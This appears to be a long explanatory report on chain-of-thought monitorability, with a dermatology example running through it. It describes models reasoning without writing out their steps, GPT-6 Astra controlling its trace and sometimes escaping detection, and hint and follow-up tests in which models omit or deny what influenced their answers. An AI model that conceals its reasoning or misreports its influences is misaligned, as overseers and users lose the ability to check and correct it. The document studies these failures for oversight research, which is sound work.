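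The numbers contain no information about the problem, but the network processes every token of its input, so each extra token adds room for parallel calculation without adding layers. Some of the benefit of extra text can therefore come from its length alone, so a long chain of thought is not necessarily a sign of careful reasoning.

### The mathematics measurements

The UK's AISI has made its own measurements using mathematics competition problems. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on the model, gives AISI's first results. Astra's 50 percent horizon was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI cautioned that Astra's figure might be inflated if some of the problems were in its training data.

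AISI's fuller report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2 December 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), Astra, without writing out its steps, solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. No model AISI had tested earlier got beyond problems of about 6 minutes.

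The three estimates for mathematics (24, 31 and 40 minutes) agree fairly well for such a new kind of measurement. They are not fully independent, because problems that had leaked into Astra's training data could raise all three. Even so, the highest estimate for earlier models is far below 24 minutes.

The time a person takes to solve a problem is also an imperfect measure of its serial depth. A person may need half an hour because the problem has many steps, or because she has to check many cases that a network can process in parallel. The tests also measure only what a model can do when told to answer immediately, not how it reaches an answer when it is free to write.

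These results are still unwelcome for a dermatologist reading a model's rationale about a ring-shaped rash. A specialist often recognizes such a rash within minutes. None of these tests involved diagnosing patients, but a model that gets 89 percent on advanced science questions without writing out steps could probably name many common skin conditions without them too. Its three sentences about scale and raised edges might have helped it decide, but the depth limit no longer gives her much reason to assume they did.

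For a proof that would take a mathematician a week, though, the model almost certainly has to write out much of the work. The depth limit therefore gives the most assurance about proofs, which experts can check on their merits anyway, and much less about quick judgements, where the model can weigh evidence without writing it out. A difficult diagnosis based on years of medical records falls in between.

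### What is driving the change

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI found that unwritten reasoning improves as a model's perplexity falls, and with some changes to its architecture.

Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of eight means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. The study used the perplexity of the base model, which is the network after pretraining on large amounts of text but before reinforcement learning.

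Models plausibly do more unwritten reasoning as they get better at prediction, because people often write down results without the working. A textbook may go straight from an equation to its solution, and a model can predict that solution reliably only if it has memorized it or can work it out inside the network. Pretraining rewards the ability to work out results internally wherever the text skips the steps.

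If so, companies cannot easily avoid the problem, because pretraining aims to lower perplexity. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), the LessWrong user draganover collected evidence that the two go together and called on all leading developers to publish both figures for their models. This correlation can't show that perplexity is the cause, since newer models also tend to differ in size, data and design.

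Perplexity has recently been falling much faster. OpenAI published perplexity figures for 13 of its models, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If the link between perplexity and unwritten reasoning holds, the faster fall could account for part of the jump between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra.

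### Reports of recurrent depth

The other possible explanation is Astra's architecture. In early September 2026, *The Information* reported that OpenAI had built Astra with a new design that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. Other press reports identified the design as recurrent depth, in which a model uses the same layers repeatedly.

In the example with the boxes, a four-layer network that did one look-up per layer could follow a chain of twelve if it ran through its layers three times before producing a token. It would write no more than before, so the reader would see none of the extra work. The limit would then depend on the number of loops as well as the number of layers.

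Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date" (quoted in Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). "Neuralese" is a nickname for reasoning that a model carries out in numbers instead of words.

Korbak, who worked at OpenAI, disagreed about the cause. He attributed the drop in Astra's monitorability to a jump in the model's intelligence, not to its architecture or to training aimed directly at its chain of thought.

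AISI's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra differ by a factor of almost nine, which is hard to explain by steady progress. But the perplexity figures suggest that progress in pretraining was not steady in 2026. To tell whether looping or pretraining progress explains the jump, researchers would need to compare models that differ only in whether they loop, and Sol and Astra differ in many other ways.

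Several people on both sides had co-written the 2025 paper that asked developers to report changes in monitorability. They included Greenblatt, Korbak and, as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The paper suggested that developers consider whether to go ahead with a design that makes reasoning unreadable, and document their decision if they release the model. It did not call for a ban on new architectures.

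### Control over the text

Even when a model has to write out its reasoning, it may be able to control what it includes. Researchers call this ability controllability and test it by giving a model instructions about its chain of thought, such as to solve a problem without mentioning a certain topic. A model that can't follow such instructions is less able to leave out selected parts of its reasoning.

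In March 2026, OpenAI reported that leading models were surprisingly bad at this, and welcomed the result. In two families of open-weight models, larger models had somewhat more control, though the effect levelled off. Models had less control when they reasoned for longer and after more post-training, which includes reinforcement learning.

The results had changed by September. In the AISI tests described in the system card, Astra followed the instruction in 93 percent of samples, compared with 48 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The later OpenAI study by Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and training on text generated by other models can each increase control. This does not strictly contradict the March result, since the effect of reinforcement learning may depend on what the training rewards, but it means that nobody can count on further training to keep control low.

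One part of the earlier finding has held up. According to 凤凰网, models still have less control over their reasoning as it gets longer, and even recent models struggle to keep following an instruction over tens of thousands of words. AISI's result also applies only to models given explicit instructions, and its report has no data on how often models leave things out in ordinary use.

OpenAI's system card for Astra reports that the model's monitorability decreased relative to GPT-5.6 Sol in the company's own tests. A passage quoted in The Stack's article *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* calls the decrease "substantial". Astra is less likely than its predecessor to reveal misconduct in its reasoning and can sometimes escape detection when instructed to.

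OpenAI also describes Astra as better aligned, meaning that it behaves more as its developers intend. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI later added that readers should interpret its alignment results alongside the limitations of monitoring. This caveat is sensible because the number of flags also depends on how easy the misbehavior is to detect.

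OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can conceal complex reasoning inside unrelated text, which supports the 2025 argument on one important point. When a problem is too hard for the model to solve without writing, the work still seems to appear in the raw trace.

However, that trace has become harder to read. AISI found that Astra writes in a more compressed style than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. A reader can generally follow it, but more of its phrases have no clear meaning, and AISI expects that context would explain only some of them. There were early signs that the reasoning becomes less legible later in tasks with many stages.

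Most outside experts would see only a summary, and AISI did not always get one. On some long tasks, up to 80 percent of the summaries were missing.

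## Which written steps affect the answer

Researchers can test whether a written step affects the answer by editing it, because later forward passes take the text as input. They delete a sentence or alter a number, let the model continue from the edited text, and check whether the answer changes. If it does, the edit mattered, but an unchanged answer is much harder to interpret.

### Four ways to disturb a chain of thought

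In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran four tests of this kind on a model with 175 billion weights. In one question, 30 percent of the people in an invented country own a television, and 24 percent of those owners have at least four. The model had to choose what percentage of the whole population owns at least four. It multiplied 0.24 by 0.3 and correctly chose 7.2 percent.

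- **Cutting the reasoning short.** The researchers kept only the first few sentences and asked for the answer. If it was already the same, the remaining sentences had not changed it.
- **Inserting a mistake.** A second model rewrote one sentence, for example turning 24 percent into 20. The original model continued from there, worked out 6 percent, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67 percent. The written figure had clearly affected its answer.
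- **Paraphrasing.** A model that had not seen the question reworded the start of the reasoning. If the exact wording carried hidden information, accuracy should have dropped.
- **Filler.** Rows of dots replaced the reasoning, to test whether extra length alone was enough to help.

Paraphrasing the reasoning made little difference and filler dots did not help, although GPT-6 Astra has since benefited from filler. The effect of cutting the reasoning varied greatly by subject. Removing all of it changed the answer more than 60 percent of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10 percent of the time on three sets of school science questions. Without reasoning, the model correctly answered 82 to 96 percent of the science questions but only 28 percent of the algebra problems.

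Model size also affected how often reasoning changed the answer. On seven of the eight tasks, it did so more often for a model with 13 billion weights than for the one with 175 billion. Lanham and colleagues warned that they had no independent view of the model's internal process, so each test could rule out one kind of unfaithfulness but not show that the reasoning was faithful.

### The advantage of a step

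Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measure the effect of each step without editing the text. They use a quantity from reinforcement learning called advantage. Let s be the question plus all the steps so far, and let a be the next step. V(s) is the probability that the model, continuing from s, will end at the same final answer as the original chain. Q(s,a) is that probability once step a is in place. The advantage of the step is the difference:

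A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

A positive advantage means the step made the final answer more likely, and a negative one means it made the answer less likely. Another version of the measure tracks the correct answer instead of the model's own.

To estimate these probabilities, they had the model write 50 new continuations from each point in the chain and counted how many reached the answer. One chain, for a geometry problem, contained two similar self-checks. In the first, the model wrote "maybe I made an error in the problem setup", and the probability did not change. In the second, it wrote "maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A". This uncovered a wrong sign, and the probability rose from about 0.52 (26 of 50 continuations) to about 0.94 (47 of 50). The advantage of that step was therefore 0.94 − 0.52 = 0.42.

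Counts out of 50 are noisy. When the probability is near one half, comparing two neighboring points reliably detects only jumps of about 28 percentage points or more. The researchers therefore pooled the counts on either side of a step and looked for lasting shifts. They called a step consequential if it was at least 95 percent likely to have moved the probability by more than 10 percentage points. When they selected steps using half of the continuations and checked them against the other half, 97 to 99 percent were confirmed. The method works less well when confidence builds gradually, because it may attribute the whole change to a single step.

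The models were small versions of Qwen3, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion weights. Each answered 180 mathematics problems ten times. The researchers also ran the smallest model in "thinking" mode, in which it writes a much longer chain, on three of the six problem sets. About 2 percent of the smallest model's steps were consequential without thinking mode, and about 0.5 percent with it. Leading models are far larger, so these percentages may not apply to them.

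In many responses, the correct answer was more likely than not from the first step onwards. The share of such responses rose from 24 to 61 percent when the smallest model used thinking mode, and from 25 to 39 percent from the smallest model to the largest. Du and colleagues conclude that thinking mode and larger model size help mainly because more problems are "effectively solved before the response begins".

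A high V(s) at the start means that the model will reliably reach the answer if it can write. It doesn't mean the model has already worked the answer out, because every continuation contains reasoning of its own. Suppose a model always solves the problem about 1071 and 462 correctly. V(s) is then 1 from the start, and writing down the remainder 147 has an advantage of zero, even if the model could not get to 21 without it. Du and colleagues acknowledge that a logically necessary step can have zero advantage. Their measure shows where the expected outcome changed, so it is most informative on problems the model sometimes gets wrong.

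A strong cue in the question can also make the written steps less likely to affect the answer. The researchers gave the smallest model 100 posts by people asking whether they had behaved badly. Without a cue, 58 percent of its responses contained a consequential step. When the researchers added that an expert thought the poster was not in the wrong, the figure fell to 15 percent, and the model agreed with the expert 95 percent of the time. A referral letter naming a diagnosis could have a similar effect when a model explains its assessment of a rash.

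### Finding the important steps by reading

Du and colleagues then tested whether a reader could tell from the text which steps affected the answer. The readers were language models given the question, the correct answer and the whole response. Larger models did better than chance when simply asked to rate the steps, but even the best fell far short of the highest score possible given the noise in the measurements.

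The researchers also trained models for the task, using the measured probabilities. They took the 0.5 percent of steps that each trained reader rated most important and checked how many were consequential:

| Problems | In responses with wrong answers | In responses with right answers |
|---|---|---|
| From the same sources as the training problems | 55–60% | 8–16% |
| From a competition not used in training | 55–72% | 18–29% |

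Picking steps at random would score about 2 percent. Because the measurements are noisy, even near-perfect readers would score only about 56 to 72 percent. The trained readers came close to that range for wrong answers but not for right ones. This is probably partly because a model often goes wrong at the step where it states its final answer, which is easy to spot. The turning points in a successful solution, which an expert would most like to find, are harder to recognize.

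People also struggle to identify which earlier steps a later step depends on. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) showed 80 university graduates a model's reasoning about simple mathematics problems. For each of 50 marked sentences, participants had to pick which of four earlier sentences, if removed, would have changed what the model wrote there. They were right 29 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent expected from guessing.

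In one problem, about a man running 60-meter sprints, the marked sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." It depended on a remark about breaking the problem down step by step. Without that remark, the model started to write something else. The earlier sentence that states the distance seems more relevant, but the model would still have written the marked sentence without it, perhaps because the distance was also in the question.

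This experiment tested whether people could predict the model's next sentence, not whether they could check the mathematics. It also counted an earlier sentence as influential only if deleting it alone made a difference, which is a questionable standard.

### Deleting steps from medical answers

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, had models answer medical exam questions step by step, then removed one sentence of the reasoning at a time and asked for the answer again. On 486 questions, removing a sentence changed Claude Opus 4.6-R's answer 1.7 percent of the time. When they kept only one sentence, the model still gave its original answer 88.9 percent of the time. They describe reasoning like this as decorative.

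The answers were very stable, but two features of the test made this likely. The model saw the question again each time, so it could solve it from scratch. The remaining sentences could also reveal the answer. In an example from the paper, the last of eleven steps names the diagnosis, so the model can still read it there when the third step is removed.

Results for other models varied widely on the same kind of question:

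| Model | Deletions that changed the answer | Original answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6-R | 1.7% | 93.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.0% | 89.0% |
| o4-mini | 24.4% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.6% | 41.6% |
| Nemotron-Ultra | 73.2% | 26.2% |

Sensitivity to deletion is not necessarily a sign of careful reasoning, because a model with low confidence in its answer may change it after almost any disturbance. Basu and Chakraborty treat a high figure in the middle column as a sign of genuine reasoning, but the two models with the highest figures got most of the questions wrong.

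### How two good reasons can both seem unnecessary

Even a perfectly run deletion test can miss steps that the model used. Suppose a model has to choose between granuloma annulare and ringworm, and its rationale contains two findings: the rash is smooth, and a skin scraping shows no fungus. The model can get these findings only from its written steps, and it combines them correctly. In this invented example, ringworm starts out three times as likely as granuloma annulare, and each finding independently multiplies the odds in favor of granuloma annulare by nine. If either finding is deleted, the other still makes granuloma annulare three times as likely as ringworm, so the model gives the same answer even though it used both findings.

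| Findings left in the text | Odds of granuloma annulare to ringworm | Probability of granuloma annulare | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 27 to 1 | 96% | Granuloma annulare |
| Smooth surface only | 3 to 1 | 75% | Granuloma annulare |
| Clear scraping only | 3 to 1 | 75% | Granuloma annulare |
| Neither | 1 to 3 | 25% | Ringworm |

The model used both findings, and without them it would have said ringworm. But deleting either one alone leaves the answer unchanged, so both count as unnecessary by this test. An unchanged answer shows only that the remaining text and the question were enough to produce it, not that the model didn't use the deleted finding.

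Basu and Chakraborty reply to this objection with a calculation, but it treats disrupting a line of reasoning as if it were the same as changing the answer. They argue that if a model has k separate lines of reasoning that are each sufficient, removing one step can disrupt at most 1/k of them, so at most 1/k of deletions should change the answer. They found a rate of 0.1 percent for GPT-5.4 on judging whether film reviews were positive, which by this logic would require 1,000 separate lines of reasoning, an absurd number. In the table, however, the rate is already zero with only two lines of reasoning.

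A model's written steps can help as a group even when single steps rarely affect the answer. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored about 55 percentage points higher on school mathematics problems when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly, but deleting a single step changed its answer only about 4 percent of the time.

Better tests measure the model's confidence as well as its answer, and alter several steps at once. In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) do both. They slightly alter the numbers in a step and measure how much the model's confidence in its original answer changes. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with those steps altered too, then average the sizes of the two effects.

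If this test deleted findings, it would easily detect the effect of the smooth surface in the example. With the scraping in place, the smooth surface raises the probability from 75 to 96 percent, a difference of 0.21. Without the scraping, the probability rises from 25 to 75 percent, a difference of 0.50. The average of the two differences is about 0.36, while Zhao and colleagues treat a step as decorative at 0.005 or below.

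Even by this fairer measure, many steps had almost no effect. On a standard set of mathematics problems, more than 30 percent of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6, a large open-weight model, were decorative, as were nearly 60 percent of those written by the smaller Qwen3.6-35B. Another large model kept most of its accuracy when the lowest-scoring half of its steps were removed. Deleting a single step is still a poor way to identify which steps contribute little.

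### When the test changes the mechanism

An edit can also change how the model uses the text. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger’s CoT*, studied this in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B as it added three-digit numbers step by step. For example, to add 111 and 435, it would write 111 + 400 = 511 and then 511 + 30 = 541. The researchers changed the second 511 to 611, so a model relying on that number would continue with 641. The model followed the altered number at this step in only 21.1 percent of 256 additions.

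To test whether the model mostly ignores what it has written at this step, the researchers looked at attention, the part of each layer that sets how much a token's computation draws on each earlier token. They recorded the attention patterns from unedited additions and forced the model to use them while it processed the edited text. The model then followed the altered number 73.3 percent of the time. With patterns recorded from other edited additions, it did so only 14.7 percent of the time, so freezing attention did not produce the effect by itself.

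The model most likely uses the written number normally but shifts its attention elsewhere when the number doesn't fit. The edit meant to reveal this dependence then hides it. The model openly corrected the mistake in nearly three quarters of the 60 continuations that the researchers classified by hand. In others it reached the right answer through an unusual calculation, such as turning 252 + 175 into 252 + 500 − 325.

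Forcing a network to use fixed attention patterns is also an intervention, and it can produce the opposite error. Kang and colleagues note earlier research showing that interventions can activate pathways a model does not normally use, which makes a part of the network look more important than it is. Their evidence also comes from a simple task, and most of the other steps they tested showed a weaker effect. It still gives reason to doubt that any edit is a neutral measurement.

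### When the model settles on an answer

Instead of editing the text, researchers can read the network's internal numbers as it writes. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, with nine open-weight models on seven sets of reasoning problems. After each step, they converted these numbers into probabilities for the next token, as if the model were about to answer. They counted the model as committed to the correct answer once its probability exceeded 0.3, and compared this with whether the answer had appeared in the text.

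The two signals matched on 61.9 percent of steps on average. The rate ranged from about 4 percent for one model on planning problems to about 92 percent for another on a broad knowledge test. In 58 percent of the detected mismatches, the model kept writing but the probability of the answer barely moved.

They then tested whether the text at those steps mattered. Replacing it left accuracy essentially unchanged, while replacing text at comparable steps lowered accuracy more. Cutting the reasoning off at one of those steps gave accuracy about 8 percentage points higher than cutting it off at a random step. Much of the later text therefore did little to produce the answer, although these checks also relied on editing the reasoning and share some of the problems of that method.

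The 61.9 percent figure measures timing, not the share of reasoning that was faithful. A probability of 0.3 is a low threshold for commitment when a question has four options, although the results were similar with thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5. The method also tracks only the correct answer. If a model is moving toward a wrong answer, both signals may show no commitment throughout, which counts as a match.

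Steps written after the model's answer is already determined can still help a reader check the argument, but the reader would be wrong to treat them as a record of how the model reached that answer.

### What an expert can conclude from a good step

A dermatologist can check a model's statement about scaly skin by examining the patient, but reading the statement tells her almost nothing about whether it affected the model's answer. An answer explained in eight sensible steps isn't necessarily based on eight considerations, and a phrase such as "let me verify this" doesn't show that the model checked anything.

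If she or her clinic can run the system again, changing the case description is usually more informative than deleting a sentence from the rationale. Deletion only removes evidence, while changing "smooth" to "scaly" replaces it with evidence for ringworm. If, as before, 90 percent of granuloma annulare rashes and 10 percent of ringworm rashes are smooth, a scaly rash makes granuloma annulare nine times less likely relative to ringworm, which cancels out the clear scraping. The odds return to 1 to 3 and the answer becomes ringworm, even though deleting the smooth surface did not change the answer.

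A changed answer would show that the diagnosis depends on the scale, but not that the written sentence about scale caused the change. She should run each version several times, because the same model can give different answers to the same question. If the answer stays the same, she can change two findings together before concluding that neither matters. Influences that the rationale doesn't mention, such as the referral letter, need a separate test because there is no sentence about them to delete.

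## Whether models report what influenced them

Researchers use the hint test to look for influences that a model doesn't mention, such as the referral letter. They add a hint to a question and check whether the model mentions it.

### How the hint test works

1. The researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
2. They ask again with a hint that points to another option, such as a note that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
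3. If the model now answers C, they conclude that the hint changed its answer. Otherwise they leave the case out.
4. They check whether the chain of thought in the remaining cases acknowledges the hint.

The score is a simple fraction:

score = changed answers that acknowledge the hint / all answers that changed to the hinted option

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 exam questions and six kinds of hint. Hints in the question text changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged that the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 7,161 of them, for a score of 69.7 percent.

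Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the correct answer to every example question in the prompt was in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position for a new question even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent. The models gave detailed reasons for their wrong answers but never mentioned the pattern.

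In April 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic published the first large result on reasoning models. When a hint had affected the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Chains of thought that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so the models were not leaving hints out to save space. The researchers acknowledged that the setting was contrived and that the questions were too easy to require a chain of thought.

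### Why the scores disagree

In Young's test, DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent for acknowledging hints, almost twice its score in Anthropic's test. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since Anthropic tested it, and that his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement.

The score depends on which model judges the transcripts. In August 2026, researchers re-ran Anthropic's test and had two models judge the same DeepSeek-R1 transcripts. Claude 3 Opus gave a score close to Anthropic's, while the newer Claude Opus 4.8 gave a much higher one. Some cases are hard to judge, such as when a model reasons to an answer and then notes that the hint gives the same answer.

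Young also scored his 10,276 cases with a second method, which looked for keywords such as "professor" and sent unclear cases to a panel of three models. The overall score rose to 82.6 percent, and the order of the hints changed:

| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose C in an earlier conversation" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes it is C | 53.9% | 97.3% |
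| Hidden data tags list C as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading software expects C | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer, C, without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor hint has the second-lowest score by one method and the highest by the other. The keyword method counts any mention of a professor, while Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the answer depended on the professor's opinion. Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh of the 12 models by one method and first by the other, although Young writes that the relative rankings are stable across the two.

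A mere mention of the letter in the chain of thought may be enough for a dermatologist. She then knows that the model processed the letter and can ask what the model's answer would have been without it.

### Raw traces, answers and summaries

Young also counted keywords separately in the raw traces and in the final answers. About 87.5 percent of traces mentioned the hint, but only 28.6 percent of answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero, so someone who read only its answers would not have learned about the hints. However, keyword counts are crude, and a final answer is not meant to repeat everything in the trace.

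The August 2026 re-run covered thirty models, but for at least 18 of them the researchers could read only summaries of the reasoning traces, which makes low scores hard to interpret. Suppose a model mentions a hint in 80 percent of its raw traces and the summarizer keeps half of those mentions. The model would score 40 percent, the same as a model that mentions the hint in 40 percent of its traces and has every mention kept. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models often followed wrong hints, and their summaries rarely acknowledged them, but nobody outside the company can tell whether the raw traces did.

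A researcher studying how a model reasons needs to test the raw trace, but a hospital that wants to know whether its doctors will learn what influenced the model's answer should test the summary, because that is what the doctors will read.

In the re-run, all thirty models also acknowledged hints less often when the hints were correct. The median gap was 34 percentage points, or about 20 after stricter checks. Correct hints were rarer in the data, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The referral letter in the rash example was also correct, and this result suggests that models are especially likely to leave out such hints.

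### Asking the model afterwards

A doctor who suspects that something unmentioned influenced a model's answer can ask the model about it. Mehta (2026) tested this approach in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, a study of 11 models and 9,154 trials that used hints pointing to wrong answers. Without special instructions, the models mentioned the hint in 394 of 1,908 trials, or 20.7 percent. When Mehta then asked whether they had noticed any hints and whether these had influenced them, they reported noticing a hint in 99.4 percent of trials.

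The 20.7 percent figure includes trials in which the hint had no effect, so it is not a hint-test score. In one such trial, a data tag marked a wrong expansion of "GDP" as verified, but the model gave the correct expansion anyway. It would be harsh to call the model's reasoning unfaithful for not mentioning the tag.

The 99.4 percent figure doesn't establish Mehta's conclusion that the models deliberately left the hints out. The hint was still in the conversation when he asked about it, so a model could find it by processing the text again. His question also suggested that there was something to find. In a separate experiment, he told models to look for and report hints, then gave them 220 questions that contained none. They reported hints in 150 (68.2 percent).

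The instruction to report hints was also followed by a fall in accuracy, from 43.6 to 27.7 percent, and a rise in the share of answers that followed the hint, from 29.5 to 53.2 percent. Differences in the questions may explain part of these changes, because Mehta did not match the questions across conditions.

One of Mehta's counts seems inconsistent with the 99.4 percent figure. Models followed a hint without mentioning it in 382 trials, and when he asked them about it, he recorded a denial in 317 of those trials. The follow-up asked both whether the model had noticed the hint and whether the hint had influenced it, and a doctor would most want to be able to trust the answer about influence. In many trials, models may have admitted seeing the hint but denied that it affected them.

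Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, put the influence in the chain of thought instead of the question, a method called Thought Injection. They asked three open-weight models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, which almost always included Einstein. They then inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning as if the model had written it. Some insertions gave an absurd reason to avoid Einstein (he is human and the model hates humans), while others gave a plausible one (pseudoscientific groups have used his name).

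Most of the lists changed. The researchers then asked why the item was missing, and counted an answer as disclosure only if it gave the inserted reason as the model's own.

| Model | Item still listed, absurd reason | Item still listed, plausible reason | Disclosed, absurd reason | Disclosed, plausible reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
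| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The models usually gave a respectable reason, such as wanting a variety of scientific fields, instead of the inserted one. The insertion had changed the list, so these explanations were wrong about the cause.

The disclosure rates may be too low, though. The researchers report 30,000 follow-up answers, one for every list with an insertion, but some of those lists still contained the item. A model can't truthfully explain why it left out Einstein if it included him. If all of DeepSeek-R1's disclosures came from lists that had changed, its rate would be 35.3 / 56.4, or about 63 percent, for plausible reasons, but still only about 7 percent for absurd ones.

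If a doctor asks a model whether a letter in the case influenced it, the reply is weak evidence, whether it is yes or no. Running the case again without the letter is a much better test.

### Contradictions without planted hints

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning in answers to ordinary questions with no planted hints. They asked models "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?" Some models systematically answered yes to both or no to both, with a coherent argument each time. The researchers tentatively suggest that these models lean towards yes or no and then write reasons to fit.

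The rate was as high as 13 percent for models in commercial use, but only 0.37 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking turned on. These same two models failed to mention most of the hints in Anthropic's test.

The results are compatible because the tests measure different things. Hint tests score only the cases where a known influence changed the answer. Reversed questions reveal an influence only if it makes the model contradict itself, so they would miss a referral letter that pushed the model towards the same diagnosis however the doctor phrased her question. Still, the low rates of contradiction suggest that reasoning models rarely rationalize this blatantly on simple comparisons.

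### Incomplete or unfaithful?

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is not an adequate explanation of a model's answer unless other evidence supports it. They list four properties of a faithful explanation:

- **Causal relevance.** Each step matters. If a step could say the opposite and the answer would stay the same, the step is irrelevant.
- **Causal dependence.** The conclusion results from the stated reasoning and not from an unstated motive.
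- **Completeness.** The explanation includes every critical cause, though not every internal calculation.
- **Soundness.** The reasoning meets the proper standards, such as those of logic or law.

They call the four jointly necessary but also write that soundness is not strictly required, because a model can itself reason badly. The ringworm case makes the second position more convincing.

One possible explanation for unfaithful chains of thought is that a network works along many paths at once, while text presents one line of argument. A chain of thought can describe only some of these paths and may omit others that affected the answer.

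They also used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent papers and found that 217 relied on the chain of thought as an account of the model's actual reasoning. Among papers on medical AI, 14 of 35 did. GPT-4o read only excerpts, but people also checked the medical papers.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) reply that the hint test confuses unfaithful explanations with incomplete ones. Any readable account has to leave things out, so a chain of thought can omit the hint and still describe other parts of the reasoning correctly. They support this with three kinds of evidence, mostly from small models with 3 to 8 billion weights.

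Researchers first applied the filler test to chains of thought that had failed the hint test. They replaced each chain with three dots and counted it as faithful by this measure if the model's answer changed. More than 20 percent of the chains passed in many settings, and 60 percent passed in one. Another test, which removed the content of single steps from the model's weights, gave higher pass rates for some models.

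They also asked whether a model would mention the hint if it had more chances. For each question, they generated 128 responses and kept the n that changed to the hinted answer. If c of these mention the hint, the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen responses mentions it is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With n = 10 and c = 2, for example, faithful@1 is 0.2 and faithful@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 0.53. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the average for one small model, gemma-3-4b, reached almost 0.9 at k = 16. It stayed below 0.5 for the other two small models. For hints in data tags or in black squares marking an option, it hardly rose at all in these models.

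This steady rise doesn't show whether a model reports incompletely or is only faithful at random. Zaman and Srivastava argue that it fits the first explanation and not the second, though they partly concede the problem for individual questions. The formula's value rises with k whenever some responses mention the hint and others don't. For a model that mentioned the hint at random 13 percent of the time, it would also reach about 0.89 with 16 responses. For one that mentioned it once in a thousand responses, it would stay nearly flat.

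A dermatologist normally reads one rationale, so faithful@1 is the relevant measure for her. If she generated 16, she might find one that mentions the letter.

Their third piece of evidence is the strongest. They took reasoning written under the influence of a hint that it did not mention, and attached it to the original question without the hint. Let p(question, reasoning) be the probability of the hinted answer. The effect that travels through the text is

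indirect effect = p(original question, hinted reasoning) − p(original question, original reasoning)

For the professor hint, this effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. The hint shaped the reasoning, which then pushed the model towards the hinted answer.

However, the reader still doesn't learn about the hint. Suppose the referral letter leads a model to write mostly about the smooth surface of the rash, and those sentences then lead it to diagnose granuloma annulare. Every sentence helped produce the diagnosis, but the dermatologist can't tell that the model would have written about ringworm if the letter had suggested it. Zaman and Srivastava would call this rationale incomplete, and Barez and colleagues would call it unfaithful because it omits a critical cause, but the dermatologist has the same problem under either term.

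In 2025 METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, tested hints that were too complex for models to use without writing out their reasoning. Such a hint might contain a long calculation that leads to option C, rather than naming C directly. A reader can then find the model's working in the chain of thought. Barez and colleagues accept that a chain of thought can be a real part of the computation on hard tasks, and suggest judging its faithfulness task by task.

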